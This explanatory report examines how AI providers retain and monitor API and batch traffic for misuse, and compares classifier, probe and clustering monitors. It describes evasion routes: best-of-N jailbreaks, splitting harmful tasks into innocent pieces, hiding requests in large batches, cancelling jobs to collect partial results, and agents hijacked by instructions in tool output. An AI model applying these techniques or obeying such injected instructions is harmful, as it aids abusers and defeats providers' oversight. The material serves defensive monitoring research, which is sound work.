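Since 9 June 2026, Anthropic has required retention for the models it calls Mythos-class on every platform that offers them. This class now includes versions 5, 5.1 and 5.2 of both Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, which share underlying models but differ in their safeguards.

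An organisation that has zero data retention must turn on 30-day retention for at least one workspace, a subdivision of its account, before it can use a Covered Model. Its other workspaces can keep zero retention, but the API rejects any calls they make to Claude Fable 5.

Once the customer turns on retention, Anthropic stores every prompt and response for 30 days. Anthropic then uses classifiers to look for patterns across the stored requests. It gives the example of best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping one will get through. The attack is plain when the prompts are viewed together, even though any one of them might look like an odd but harmless question. Anthropic also mentions state espionage and data extortion, where a campaign may consist of many ordinary-looking technical tasks.

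Anthropic's employees can't read the stored conversations by default. If an automated system flags one, a small group of approved reviewers may open it, and a tamper-proof log records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless a system has flagged it or the law requires keeping it. Some customers can also control the encryption keys and receive their own logs of who accessed the data.

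Anthropic keeps safety records for 30 days and doesn't mention an exception for batches. If a customer ran 100,000 prompts through Claude Fable 5.2 and deleted the batch the same afternoon, the deletion would presumably remove only the job's own data, not the safety record. Otherwise, customers could easily evade the rule by deleting their batches.

Anthropic expected the policy to be "unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention", according to a risk report quoted in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*. It also saw a real risk to its business, especially if competitors didn't follow. A company rarely adopts a rule it expects to lose sales over unless it sees some benefit, so this is moderate evidence that Anthropic considers review across requests important, though it doesn't show how many attacks the stored data has helped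 to find.

### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

OpenAI announced its alternative, Private Safety Processing, in August 2026. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes it as a way to examine related interactions together without letting OpenAI's staff read them. OpenAI began introducing it in phases on 22 September, according to *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, a summary of the implementation guide and the surrounding terms by the AI consultancy Convective.

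Customers first set up storage that they control on Amazon S3 or Azure. OpenAI's classifiers check each request, much as before. When a classifier refers an exchange for further review, or a sampling rule selects it, the system encrypts the prompt and answer and writes them to the customer's storage. Each record expires after 30 days, and the customer has to make sure its own deletion rules don't remove it sooner. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to the record's location, but no copy of the text.

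Automated systems can then look for patterns across related exchanges. OpenAI's head of product policy, Aleah Houze, gave reporters the example of someone who asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation and, in a later one, about remote access and what security tools can detect. Either conversation could come from a student or a network administrator, but together they may indicate a planned attack.

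If the system finds a risk, OpenAI receives the category and severity of the alert and decides whether to act against the account. The customer gets the full alert and can investigate with its own records. If it thinks OpenAI has made a mistake, it can share the relevant text in an appeal. OpenAI is also developing a version in which it stores the encrypted data itself and the customer holds the keys.

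This gives customers more privacy than Anthropic's rule, but the stored record is less complete. Anthropic keeps all traffic on its Covered Models, whereas Private Safety Processing stores only exchanges that a classifier refers or a sampling rule selects. In Houze's example, neither conversation is especially suspicious by itself. If no classifier referred either one and the system sampled one exchange in 100 at random (an invented rate), it would store both in only about one in 10,000 such cases. OpenAI may be able to compensate by sampling more cleverly or by using signals from exchanges it hasn't stored.

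Sampling works much better against bulk abuse. At the same invented rate, the fraud ring's 40,000 fake reviews would produce about 400 stored examples, more than enough to reveal the pattern. Private Safety Processing could therefore examine large batches well, if it covers batch jobs.

A human reviewer at OpenAI also can't check the evidence unless the customer shares it. An honest customer can share it to correct a false alarm, but a dishonest one has no reason to, so OpenAI must decide from the category and severity alone. OpenAI has a commercial reason to favour this design. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* notes that The Wall Street Journal interpreted it as an attempt to win over customers who disliked Anthropic's rule.

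#### Whether it covers batch jobs

OpenAI's endpoint table and announcement leave unclear whether Private Safety Processing reviews any batches from zero-retention customers. The table lists batches as ineligible for zero data retention and for the version of Private Safety Processing in which OpenAI stores the content. OpenAI adds that its endpoint limits still apply to customers who combine zero data retention with the new system. The simplest interpretation is that the new system doesn't cover batches.

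OpenAI could also be passing batch prompts and answers through Private Safety Processing. Batches are ineligible for zero data retention because OpenAI has to hold their files, but that wouldn't prevent the processing. Neither the August announcement nor Convective's summary of the implementation guide mentions batches.

Even without the new system, these batches may get limited review across requests. OpenAI could keep its count of an organisation's high-risk requests to GPT-5 using only classifier results, without storing text. That count would reveal a customer who submitted thousands of obviously dangerous prompts, but it would probably miss a campaign of requests that each look harmless, which is the problem Private Safety Processing is supposed to solve.

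If the simplest interpretation is right, OpenAI reviews live requests from customers with zero data retention more closely than it reviews their batches. This gap would affect only customers whom OpenAI had already approved.

### How the rules change on cloud platforms

Many companies buy the same models through AWS, Google Cloud or Microsoft, which have their own rules for logging and review. On AWS, the rules depend on the model. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* sets a 30-day retention limit for OpenAI's models, except its open-weight models, and the limit covers only traffic that a classifier has flagged. Automated systems examine that traffic offline. Eligible customers can request zero data retention.

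AWS keeps all traffic for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 for up to 30 days, and its employees may review what the classifiers flag. AWS processes the data itself and doesn't share it with the companies that made the models. Bedrock's abuse rules list no similar storage for other models, except for suspected child sexual abuse images.

AWS gives zero data retention until 31 December 2026 to Fable customers who qualify for Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, a programme that Anthropic has been developing with its customers. After that, the 30-day rule will apply to all their traffic. Under the programme's plans, they would hold the data in their own storage with their own encryption keys. This would bring Anthropic's approach closer to OpenAI's, although customers would store all their traffic instead of a selection.

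Google's rules depend on the model and the contract. For most of its own models, Google uses automated classifiers to detect abuse. If they flag something suspicious, Google may log the prompts for up to 90 days, and authorised employees can then assess them and contact the customer. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separate contract from Google's standard online terms, are exempt from this logging by default.

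Google has a different rule for models it designates as Google Frontier Models. The only one so far is a version of Gemini 4 Argon with looser restrictions on cybersecurity work. Google may log prompts and answers for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. Its software breaks the text into anonymised "shingles", short overlapping fragments that make it easier to find near-identical prompts. Customers with a master agreement are also exempt from human review under this rule, but their data is still analysed automatically.

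The strictest rules apply to powerful third-party models that Google calls "Advanced AI". These include every version of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, and OpenAI's GPT Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna. Google keeps logs of all prompts and answers for up to 30 days, and both Google and the model's developer use automated tools to look for abuse. An administrator must accept these terms once for each project before anyone can use the models. Some developers offer zero data retention, which exempts approved projects from these rules.

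| Platform and traffic | Kept for abuse monitoring | Human review |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, OpenAI's unpublished-weight models | Flagged traffic, up to 30 days | None described |
| AWS, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 | All traffic, up to 30 days | Possible for flagged traffic |
| Google's ordinary models, online terms | Flagged prompts, up to 90 days | Possible |
| Google's ordinary models, master agreement | Nothing by default | None by default |
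| Google Frontier Models | Prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Only for customers on online terms |
| "Advanced AI" on Google Cloud | All prompts and answers, up to 30 days | Possible for flagged prompts |

The AWS and Google documents are undated, but both cover models released in 2026. Neither gives a separate rule for batches, so whether they cover batch jobs has to be inferred from general wording. Taken literally, "all traffic" and "all prompts and responses" include batch jobs, and it would be strange for a provider to demand a complete record and then omit its largest jobs.

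Google also treats some trusted customers more strictly than ordinary ones. Many recent Claude Opus and Sonnet models count as "Advanced AI" only when customers use them through Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which gives vetted security teams more freedom. In return, these teams must accept full logging, so Google could log every line of their batch jobs. Companies that use the same models without special access fall outside those terms.

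Google and Anthropic give different accounts of what happens to data from the Covered Models. Google requires customers of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to share their prompts and answers with Anthropic for abuse monitoring, while Anthropic states that the retained data stays in Google's cloud. Both could be true if Anthropic's tools analyse the data without moving it, but neither company describes the arrangement that way. The difference matters for detection because an attacker who spreads work across Google Cloud and Anthropic's own API would be easier to spot if one company could compare both sets of records.

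The records kept of OpenAI's GPT Sol use depend heavily on who sells it. When a customer buys directly from OpenAI on the default terms, OpenAI's abuse log may hold their prompts and answers for up to 30 days. Through AWS, only flagged traffic is kept that long, while Google keeps all of it. If a customer is approved for zero data retention, none of these logs may contain their content.

Even with the same provider and model, a customer's contract can affect logging and review more than whether the requests are batch or live. Suppose a start-up on Google's online terms and a bank with a master agreement both use an ordinary Gemini model. If the start-up sends one suspicious live prompt, Google may log it for 90 days and have an employee read it. If the bank submits a batch of 200,000 requests, Google by default wouldn't log the prompts for abuse review, even if a classifier flagged them.

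## How detection changes when nobody is waiting for the answer

Retention rules and contracts determine which records a provider can examine. The timing and shape of the traffic also affect how much abuse the provider can find in those records, and how soon. Providers don't publish detection rates for live and batch requests side by side, so any comparison is theoretical for now. The comparison below is based on how each mode works, and its traffic figures and error rates are hypothetical unless a source is named.

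### Checking before release

Suppose an abuser sends 50 harmful requests a minute to a live API, the model answers them all, and the provider takes six hours to notice and close the account. The abuser will have received 50 × 360 = 18,000 harmful answers. This total is the request rate multiplied by the detection delay, so halving the delay halves the total.

A batch customer usually receives all the results at once, when the job ends. Suppose the abuser puts the same 18,000 requests into one batch, which finishes in 40 minutes. A provider that detects the abuse after 30 minutes can withhold every answer, whereas the live API would already have released 1,500. If detection takes 50 minutes, the abuser may have downloaded all 18,000, compared with 2,500 on the live API. Batch is therefore safer than the live API when the provider detects abuse before the job ends, and often more dangerous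 when it detects abuse later.

The provider can avoid the second outcome by holding the results until its checks finish. Even if detection took six hours, the provider could still withhold every harmful answer, and an honest customer would have the file in under seven hours. Anthropic's 24-hour limit on batches leaves plenty of time for checks. A quick first pass could clear most jobs, so only suspicious ones would have to wait.

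Anthropic, OpenAI and Microsoft don't describe such a hold in their batch guides. OpenAI's batches pass through a "validating" stage before they run and a "finalizing" stage afterwards. Either stage could include a safety check, but OpenAI says only that the first validates the input file and the second prepares the results. These omissions are weak evidence that nobody holds batches for checks, since a company might not want abusers to know.

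The holds that providers document apply to live requests, where delay is more of a nuisance. OpenAI holds back some live answers in ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and the API for extra checks, according to its *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests*. Similarly, AWS's customer guardrails by default hold back each portion of a streamed answer until they have scanned it, which improves accuracy but slows the stream, according to AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content*. If these delays are acceptable when someone is waiting for the answer, longer ones should be easier to justify for non-interactive jobs.

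A hold would need to cover jobs that end early. A cancelled batch at Anthropic may contain partial results, and Microsoft and OpenAI also return any results completed before the cancellation. If a provider checked only jobs that finished normally, an abuser could cancel after half an hour and collect the answers that were ready.

Holding the results also doesn't prevent harm that happens while the job is running. Anthropic lets batch items run code and use connectors to outside services, and withholding the final text doesn't undo what the model did with them. Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi (2026), in *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark*, define a "harm window" that opens when an AI agent first commits to something harmful and closes when it carries out the overall goal. In one of their examples, the agent commits to sending a phishing email at message 25 and mails the stolen data to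 the attacker at message 68. An alarm at message 71 is too late, even if nobody has collected the agent's final answer. The typical window in their data is 10 messages long when a user splits a harmful task into innocent-looking steps, and only 2 when a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output hijacks the agent.

The number of answers can also be a poor measure of harm. With fake reviews, 18,000 are much worse than 18, but an abuser may want only one usable recipe for a nerve agent. A hold is most valuable in the case of the recipe, because on a live channel even detecting it a minute late is too late.

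### Why most flags are wrong

Extra time helps only if the provider can use it to tell harmful requests from harmless ones. For example, a classifier might catch 95% of harmful requests and wrongly flag 1% of harmless ones. If 10 out of 100,000 requests are harmful, it will catch 9.5 of them on average and wrongly flag about 1,000 harmless requests, so fewer than 1 in 100 of its flags will be correct.

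The result depends heavily on how common harmful requests are. If they made up 1% of the traffic, about half of the same classifier's flags would be correct, and at 5%, 83% would be. Test sets often contain equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, which makes a classifier look far more reliable than it would be in use. *SITO* (2026), a test of a commercial text-safety service, therefore also estimates how many flags would be correct if 1%, 5% or 10% of texts were harmful. Even 1% is a hundred times the rate in the example.

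People tend to overlook this effect, an error statisticians call the base-rate fallacy. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) works through the effect for a hypothetical small computer installation that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each affecting about ten records. If detection software caught every intrusion and wrongly flagged 1 in 100,000 harmless records, about two-thirds of its alarms would be real. If it wrongly flagged 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention.

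The classifier in the batch example has the same problem. Catching all 10 harmful requests instead of 9.5 would barely change the share of flags that are correct. To raise that share to half, the provider would have to cut the false positive rate from 1% to about 0.01%. Research benchmarks often permit much higher false positive rates. Pramod and colleagues compare monitors by how much misuse they catch while flagging fewer than 10% of harmless conversations. That limit is workable for research, but it would allow nearly 10,000 false alarms in a batch of 100,000.

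With more time, a provider can run a slower second check on only the flagged requests. If this check had the same error rates as the first and its errors were independent, about 9 harmful requests and 10 harmless ones would remain flagged, so almost half the remaining flags would be correct. The real gain would be smaller because two classifiers tend to misjudge the same unusual texts. A provider can also run a second check on live requests, but it must either delay the answer or send it before the check finishes.

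A provider can also wait to gather evidence before acting against an account. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* derives the best time to wait before acting on an alarm when few users are hackers, a setting where acting on every alarm is costly and ignoring alarms makes the detector useless. In its simulations, a simplified version of this rule did better than policies often used in practice, such as acting after a set number of strikes. An abuser on a live API keeps collecting answers during the wait, but when a batch is held, the main drawback is the delay for honest customers.

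### Counting flags across a job

The number of flags in a job can be more informative than any single flag. With the same classifier, a harmless batch of 100,000 requests produces about 1,000 flags. This total varies by chance with a standard deviation (typical spread) of about 31, so nearly all harmless jobs of this size would have between 900 and 1,100 flags.

| Harmful requests in a job of 100,000 | Expected flags | Standard deviations above a harmless job |
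|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 1,019 | 0.6 |
| 100 | 1,094 | 3 |
| 200 | 1,188 | 6 |
| 5,000 | 5,700 | About 150 |

A job that is 5% harmful is obvious from its flag count, but a job with only 20 harmful requests is not, because more than a quarter of harmless jobs would have as many flags by chance. The classifier still flags about 19 of those 20 requests, so blocking every flagged request would leave the abuser with about one answer. It would also block about 1,000 harmless requests. A provider that finds this unacceptable has to make the classifier less sensitive or look for the 19 harmful requests among the false alarms. At a minute each, a person would need about 17 hours to read all the flagged requests.

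As jobs get bigger, the smallest detectable share of harmful requests falls, but the number that can go unnoticed rises. In a job of 1,000 requests, about 10 harmful ones (1%) are enough to push the total three standard deviations above normal. In a job of 100,000, it takes about 100 (0.1%). An abuser could therefore hide 20 dangerous questions better in a larger job, but would have to pay for the extra requests. At Anthropic's batch rates, 100,000 requests of the size priced earlier cost about $15 on Claude Haiku 5.5 and $600 on Claude Opus 5.5.

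Providers can do the same arithmetic on live traffic by counting an account's flags over a day or a week. Microsoft's abuse score for Azure customers already considers how often their traffic triggers its classifiers. In June 2026, OpenAI described a milder response. If an account had recently sent many risky cybersecurity or biology requests, OpenAI could temporarily run additional checks on all the account's requests to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever their subject. Closer checking is a sensible first response when most individual flags are wrong, because a customer flagged by mistake loses some time rather than their account.

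Batch processing makes the counting easier because each batch is a ready-made unit. It can also make the count more useful, because a provider that holds back the results knows the total before the customer receives any answers. On a live channel, the customer already has most of the answers by the time the count looks suspicious.

### When the mistakes are not independent

The standard deviation of 31 is correct only if the classifier's mistakes are independent, like separate coin tosses. Requests in a batch are often too similar for that. If a garden supplier asks for 80,000 product descriptions and the shared instructions mention poisons, the classifier may make the same mistake thousands of times, while another supplier's job might not trigger it at all.

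Suppose the false positive rate still averages 1% but varies between jobs, with a standard deviation of one percentage point. For jobs of 100,000 requests, the standard deviation of the number of flags then rises from 31 to about 1,000. To keep the alarm at three standard deviations above average, the provider would have to raise it from about 1,094 flags to about 4,000. A job with about 3,000 harmful requests would then usually not set it off. The job with 5,000 would still stand out, but less clearly, because some harmless jobs would probably have very high totals too.

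Some legitimate work will routinely produce high flag totals. A forum's batch of 100,000 comments for moderation will include the threats and abuse that the forum wants to find. A hospital's batch of questions about overdoses could easily produce more flags than a batch used for a small fraud. Companies also use batches for red-teaming, deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses. Anthropic acknowledges that harmless work in cybersecurity, the life sciences and machine learning can trigger its classifiers, and OpenAI expects its cybersecurity safeguards to flag some legitimate research.

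A provider can tell such jobs apart in several ways. It can compare a job with the customer's earlier ones, although this works poorly for new customers, and a change in an established customer's jobs may only mean a new project. It can also read a sample of the flagged items. In the job with 5,000 harmful requests, about 17 of any 20 flagged items would be harmful, so a reviewer could confirm the problem in a few minutes. If the garden supplier's instructions had caused the flags, the reviewer would see the same harmless mention of poison in all 20.

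Checking answers separately from prompts helps a provider distinguish moderation work from misuse. A forum's moderation prompts may be full of abuse, but the answers may be single words such as "threat" or "acceptable". In a job that generates threats, the prompts may look bland while the answers are harmful. Separate checks help less with red-teaming, where both prompts and answers may be harmful and the provider has to know who the customer is. Under Microsoft's process, customers can usually explain or fix the behaviour before losing access, except in severe or repeated cases. This lets an honest red team explain its work, though a dishonest customer can also invent an explanation.

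### What a batch hides and what it reveals

In a chat, the provider can see how a user responds to each answer. A user who rephrases a request after a refusal, or follows an innocent question with a more pointed one, reveals something about their aims. A batch lacks this evidence because the customer writes the whole file in advance, even when an item contains a long conversation.

Timing also becomes less informative. According to Axelsson, James P. Anderson's 1980 report, a founding work on intrusion detection, proposed catching impostors by their unusual hours and abnormal frequency, volume or pattern of use. A batch of 100,000 requests has one submission time, and the provider's queue determines when each request runs. Unusual volume is still easy to see, which helps if a thief uses a stolen key to submit a huge job from an account that normally makes a few hundred calls a day.

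With a batch, the provider has every prompt before the model answers the first. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) lists signs that somebody is copying a model by collecting its answers, including bursts of queries, successive prompts that differ by only a word or two, and the variety of the answers. A provider has to piece these signs together from its logs for live requests, if it kept any, but it can compare all the prompts in a batch in one pass and add the answers to the comparison later.

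However, repetition is poor evidence of abuse because ordinary batch jobs are also repetitive. Anthropic even encourages repetition: customers who reuse the same text across the requests in a batch can get a further discount through caching, which avoids processing that text again each time. High volume is just as ambiguous. Elastic warns that evaluation pipelines, chat applications and load tests will exceed any fixed threshold in its detection rule for security teams, *AWS Bedrock High-Frequency Single-Model Inference API Probing*. Slow probing, or probing spread over several sets of credentials, will evade the rule.

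Repetition in a batch makes it faster to review. If 50,000 requests share an instruction to praise a hotel in the voice of an invented guest, a reviewer who reads that instruction once understands all of them. The provider can then concentrate on the parts that vary and on the few items that don't fit the pattern. An abuser who wants to hide 20 dangerous questions in a file of 100,000 requests has to make them resemble the rest, which is harder than just adding them to the file.

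Whether a batch exposes an attack split into harmless-looking pieces depends on how the provider examines it. Pramod and colleagues use attacks with three to thirteen requests each, usually about seven. An abuser who submits such an attack in a single batch has to write every request in advance, since none can draw on another's answer, and the provider receives them all in one file. But Anthropic lets customers mix unrelated requests in a batch, so the seven pieces could be scattered among 100,000 requests. A file of that size contains about 5 billion pairs of requests, far too many for a language model to compare one by one. The provider would first have to group related requests with a method that needs less computation, which might miss pieces that share no obvious vocabulary. The abuser could also spread the pieces over several batches or accounts.

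A batch job, like a live API request, also has a paying customer behind it. This is an advantage over free chat, where an account may have little more than an email address.

| Evidence | Chat app | Live API | Batch job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactions to each answer | Yes | Sometimes | Only in later jobs |
| Time between requests | Yes | Yes | Only between jobs |
| All requests visible before the first answer | No | No | Yes |
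| Repeated templates | Rare | Visible over many calls | Visible on submission |
| Paying customer | Not on free accounts | Yes | Yes |

An abuser can make up for the missing feedback by working out a prompt live and then running it thousands of times in a batch. This sequence isn't suspicious in itself, since Anthropic advises customers to try a single request on the live API before submitting a batch. But if the live trials included a string of refusals, the provider would have good reason to hold the batch, though it would miss the connection if it analysed the two channels separately.

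### What checking costs at half price

Batch requests sell for half the live price, so a check that costs the same for both takes twice the share of batch revenue. Suppose checking 100,000 requests costs $60. On Claude Opus 5.5, a provider would earn about $1,200 from those requests live and $600 as a batch, so the check would take 5% of the live revenue and 10% of the batch revenue. This gives a provider a financial reason to check batches less thoroughly.

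The choice of model can matter much more, since revenue per request differs 40-fold between the two models but only twofold between live and batch. On Claude Haiku 5.5, the same requests bring in about $30 live and $15 as a batch, so the $60 check would cost more than the provider earned in either mode. A provider that set its scrutiny by revenue alone would drop the check from its cheap models long before it dropped it from batches of its best ones.

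Checking a batch may also cost less than checking live requests. Microsoft says Azure stores batch data until processing capacity becomes available, and a provider could likewise delay automated checks until it has spare capacity. If this halved the cost of the checks, they would take the same share of revenue as live checks. A provider could save more by examining a shared template once instead of 80,000 times. Human review doesn't get cheaper this way, because a reviewer's time costs the same for batch and live requests.

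The batch discount halves the price of a request but doesn't reduce the harm it can do. An abuser with $600 can buy 100,000 requests on Opus 5.5 in a batch but only 50,000 live. If the provider spent 5% of revenue on checks in both cases, it would have the same $30 to examine twice as many requests in the batch.

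## Experiments on monitors and what they cost

Recent experiments put the cost of some checks far below $60 per 100,000 requests, a price that would be hard to justify on a cheap model. In November 2026, Reflection AI published tests of its Iris Cyber Probe, a small classifier for detecting hacking and other cyber misuse while a model is running. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) compared the probe with text monitors, separate language models that read a conversation and rate it for harm.

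### How a probe works and what it caught

A text monitor has to process the whole conversation again, which takes a lot of computing. A probe instead reuses the monitored model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each layer produces for each token. These lists encode information about the text so far. In Beam, Reflection's own model, each list has 5,120 numbers. For every token of the prompt and the answer, the Iris probe takes the list from one layer, compresses it to 64 numbers and combines these with a running memory of the conversation to give a harm score between 0 and 1. It raises an alert if the score passes a threshold.

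The probe was trained on about a million passages that a language model had labelled as harmful or harmless. It needs roughly 690,000 arithmetic operations per token, while Beam needs about 46 billion, counting two operations for each of the 23 billion parameters it uses per token.

The main test used 6,282 recorded sessions of AI agents, divided into passages that each held one request, action or explanation. The researchers tuned each monitor on other sessions so that it flagged at most 5% of the harmless ones. The probe caught 93.1% of the harmful passages in the test, while Kimi K3, the best of three text monitors, caught 72.7%.

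| Test and setting | Probe: caught | Probe: harmless flagged | Kimi K3: caught | Kimi K3: harmless flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passages, 5% | 93.1% | 10.8% | 72.7% | 7.2% |
| Whole sessions, 5% | 94.1% | 5.4% | 92.6% | 5.9% |
| Whole sessions, 1% | 80.2% | 1.0% | 64.9% | 1.2% |
| Isolated requests, 5% | 78.7% | 5.7% | 75.5% | 2.9% |
| Isolated requests, 1% | 67.6% | 2.0% | 57.6% | 0.1% |

The large gap is in finding the exact passage where the harm occurs. When the monitors only had to flag a harmful session somewhere, the probe and the text monitors were nearly level at the 5% setting, although the probe kept a clear lead at the stricter setting. The probe also had the advantage of training on the same kind of sessions and labels as those in the test, while the text monitors were general-purpose models following written instructions. The result is good evidence that a probe can match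 a text monitor on familiar material with much less compute, and weaker evidence that activations are better to monitor than text.

A typical batch item is one prompt and one answer, so the tests on isolated requests match it most closely. The researchers used 1,000 harmful cybersecurity requests and 750 harmless ones. At equal false positive rates below 10%, all three text monitors did slightly better than the probe. Low false positive rates matter most for large jobs. At the 1% setting, the probe flagged 15 of the 750 harmless requests and Kimi K3 flagged one. In a batch of 100,000 similar questions, the probe would raise about 2,000 false alarms and Kimi K3 perhaps 130. Ordinary product descriptions should cause far fewer, since the harmless requests in the test were security questions chosen because models tend to refuse them by mistake.

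The researchers replayed the 1,282 successful attempts out of 15,507 that an automated attacker had earlier made on Beam. The probe flagged all but 87, mostly before the answer began. The attacker had received no feedback from the probe, so the test doesn't show how well the probe would work against someone adapting to it. An abuser submitting a single batch is in much the same position, but can learn from the results before submitting the next one.

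### Whether cheap inference is too cheap to check

The often-quoted figure for the probe is a 0.6% loss of output with 64 simultaneous users. That figure excludes the extra GPU (the processor that runs AI models) that ran the probe. Beam already used four GPUs, so adding another increased the hardware by 25% and reduced output per GPU by about 20%. Running the probe on one of the original four GPUs was more efficient, with a 4.8% loss of output. The typical wait for the first word rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds, which a batch customer would not notice.

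A 4.8% loss means about 5% more computing for the same output. If a provider's computing costs no more than it charges, the probe would add at most about $30 to the provider's cost for a $600 batch on Claude Opus 5.5, and less than $1 for a $15 batch on Claude Haiku 5.5. These estimates assume that Beam's percentage holds for other models. They still weaken the argument that cheap inference brings in too little money to cover monitoring, because a probe's cost scales with the cost of running the model. The argument is stronger when the monitor is a second large model that reads everything.

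Probes are expensive to build, since each works with only one model and needs a great deal of labelled data. But a provider that has already built one for live traffic can reuse it for batches. The probe has to run during the job, because the activations normally disappear afterwards. Postponing the check to a quieter hour would mean saving the activations or passing the text through the model again.

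Other developers' figures vary widely. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's filters for weapons-related requests increased the computing needed for inference by 23.7% and the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary Claude conversations by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cut both figures with a cascade, in which a probe screens all traffic and passes only suspicious exchanges to a check that needs more computing. The cascade used a fortieth of the computing of the paper's best single classifier, which used about 1.5 times as much as the 2025 filters. Multiplying these figures gives an overhead of roughly 1% of inference computing, though the models involved were not the same.

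The cascade flagged 0.05% of real traffic, or about 50 requests in 100,000. That is still five times the false positive rate at which half the flags would be correct in the earlier base-rate example, but a person could read 50 requests in an hour. Testers spent more than 1,700 hours trying to get past the system and found no single method that got fully detailed answers to all eight forbidden questions. The system covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so its results are weak evidence of how cheaply a provider could detect fraud or fake reviews.

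Google's results with cyber misuse are similar. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) reports that probes could match a language-model monitor at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash only for the 8% of prompts where the probe was least certain gave fewer errors than using Flash for every prompt, although the margins of error were wide. Probes trained on short prompts did poorly on long ones until the researchers redesigned the probes, and the new designs did little to stop attackers who adapted to them.

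OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives a much higher figure for the company's internal work, where monitoring takes roughly 20% of the computing used for the inference it covers. The company runs classifiers on the model's activations at every token, then sends possible problems to automated investigators that use progressively more computing. The system covers training and evaluation runs in which models use tools, and these runs are also non-interactive. Earlier monitoring concentrated on the runs OpenAI considered riskiest and missed some others that used tools. OpenAI expanded the coverage in August 2026, after a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and early signs that a forthcoming model might be dangerously good at hacking.

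| System | Traffic | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| *Constitutional Classifiers* | Claude conversations | 23.7% more computing |
| *Constitutional Classifiers++* | Claude production traffic | 1/40 of a single large classifier |
| Gemini probe with Flash | Cyber-related test prompts | About 1/50 of using Flash alone |
| Iris Cyber Probe, shared GPU | Simulated agent work | 4.8% less output |
| OpenAI's internal monitoring | Training and evaluation with tools | About 20% of the computing monitored |

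An engineering test in *Undercurrent* (2026) found no measurable slowdown from probes. However, the test ran GPT-2, a small model from 2019, without a GPU, so it is weak evidence of how probes would affect the speed of a modern service.

### One benchmark for two kinds of attack

Researchers have usually tested monitors against one kind of attack at a time. The October 2026 benchmark by Pramod and colleagues covers both harmful tasks split into innocent-looking requests and agents hijacked through a tool's output. It puts about 6,200 transcripts into one format, including harmless counterparts and versions in which the agent refuses to continue.

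The researchers compared 17 monitor configurations. Fourteen were general-purpose models with different instructions, and the other three used two specialised safety classifiers, Llama Guard 4 and Qwen3Guard. The instructions varied in how much of a transcript the monitor saw and whether it judged people's requests or the agent's actions. The table gives results for four monitors running on Google's Gemma 4, each of which flagged fewer than 10% of harmless transcripts. "In time" means the monitor raised its first flag within the harm window described earlier.

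| Monitor | Divided tasks caught | In time | Hijacked agents caught | In time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges the agent's latest action alone | 78% | 33% | 82% | 62% |
| Reads the conversation and judges the requests | 96% | 17% | No usable setting | n/a |
| Reads the conversation and judges the latest action | 94% | 43% | 99.7% | 95% |
| Picks out suspicious quotations, then scores them | 93% | 50% | 99.5% | 90% |

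The monitor that judged requests was the best at catching divided tasks, but its performance on hijacked agents was close to chance. It had to flag at least 63% of harmless transcripts to catch any hijacked agents. A provider that chose this monitor for its results on divided tasks would be poorly protected wherever batch items can use tools.

Every monitor timed its alarms poorly on divided tasks, usually by raising them too early, at a preparatory step. With a live agent, an early flag may interrupt work that would have been harmless. When a provider holds a finished batch for review, there is no work to interrupt and the complete transcript is available, so the share caught is a better guide than the share caught in time. This applies only to items that couldn't act on outside systems while they ran.

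When the agent refused at the first harmful step, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of transcripts on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these as false alarms because no harm followed. A provider looking for abusive accounts might disagree, since repeated refused requests are useful evidence about a customer.

Rereading the whole conversation at every step is expensive. For a transcript of 40 equally long messages, the monitor processes 1 + 2 + … + 40 = 820 messages' worth of text, compared with 40 for a single reading. A provider could read a finished batch item once, although the benchmark didn't measure how accurate that would be. The transcripts are also artificial, with a single model writing the agents' replies and simulating the tools, so results on real traffic could be quite different.

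### Monitors that read related requests together

To catch a task divided among separate batch items, a provider has to examine related items together, as OpenAI intends with Private Safety Processing.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a monitor that looks for attacks spread across accounts. An ordinary monitor scores each request for suspicion. The system then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and groups it with similar requests. Once a cluster contains enough moderately suspicious requests from different sessions, a language model compares the most suspicious ones to determine whether they belong to one attack.

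The researchers hid cybersecurity attacks in simulated traffic and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any part of it. With 10 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the clustering monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks while wrongly blocking 2.4% to 3.1% of harmless conversations. An ordinary monitor caught 75% while wrongly blocking a similar share. With 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, the catch rate fell to 66% for the clustering monitor and 55% for the ordinary one, with about 1.5% of harmless conversations blocked. About 99% of requests took hardly any longer with the clustering monitor than with the ordinary one, because it seldom needed the language model.

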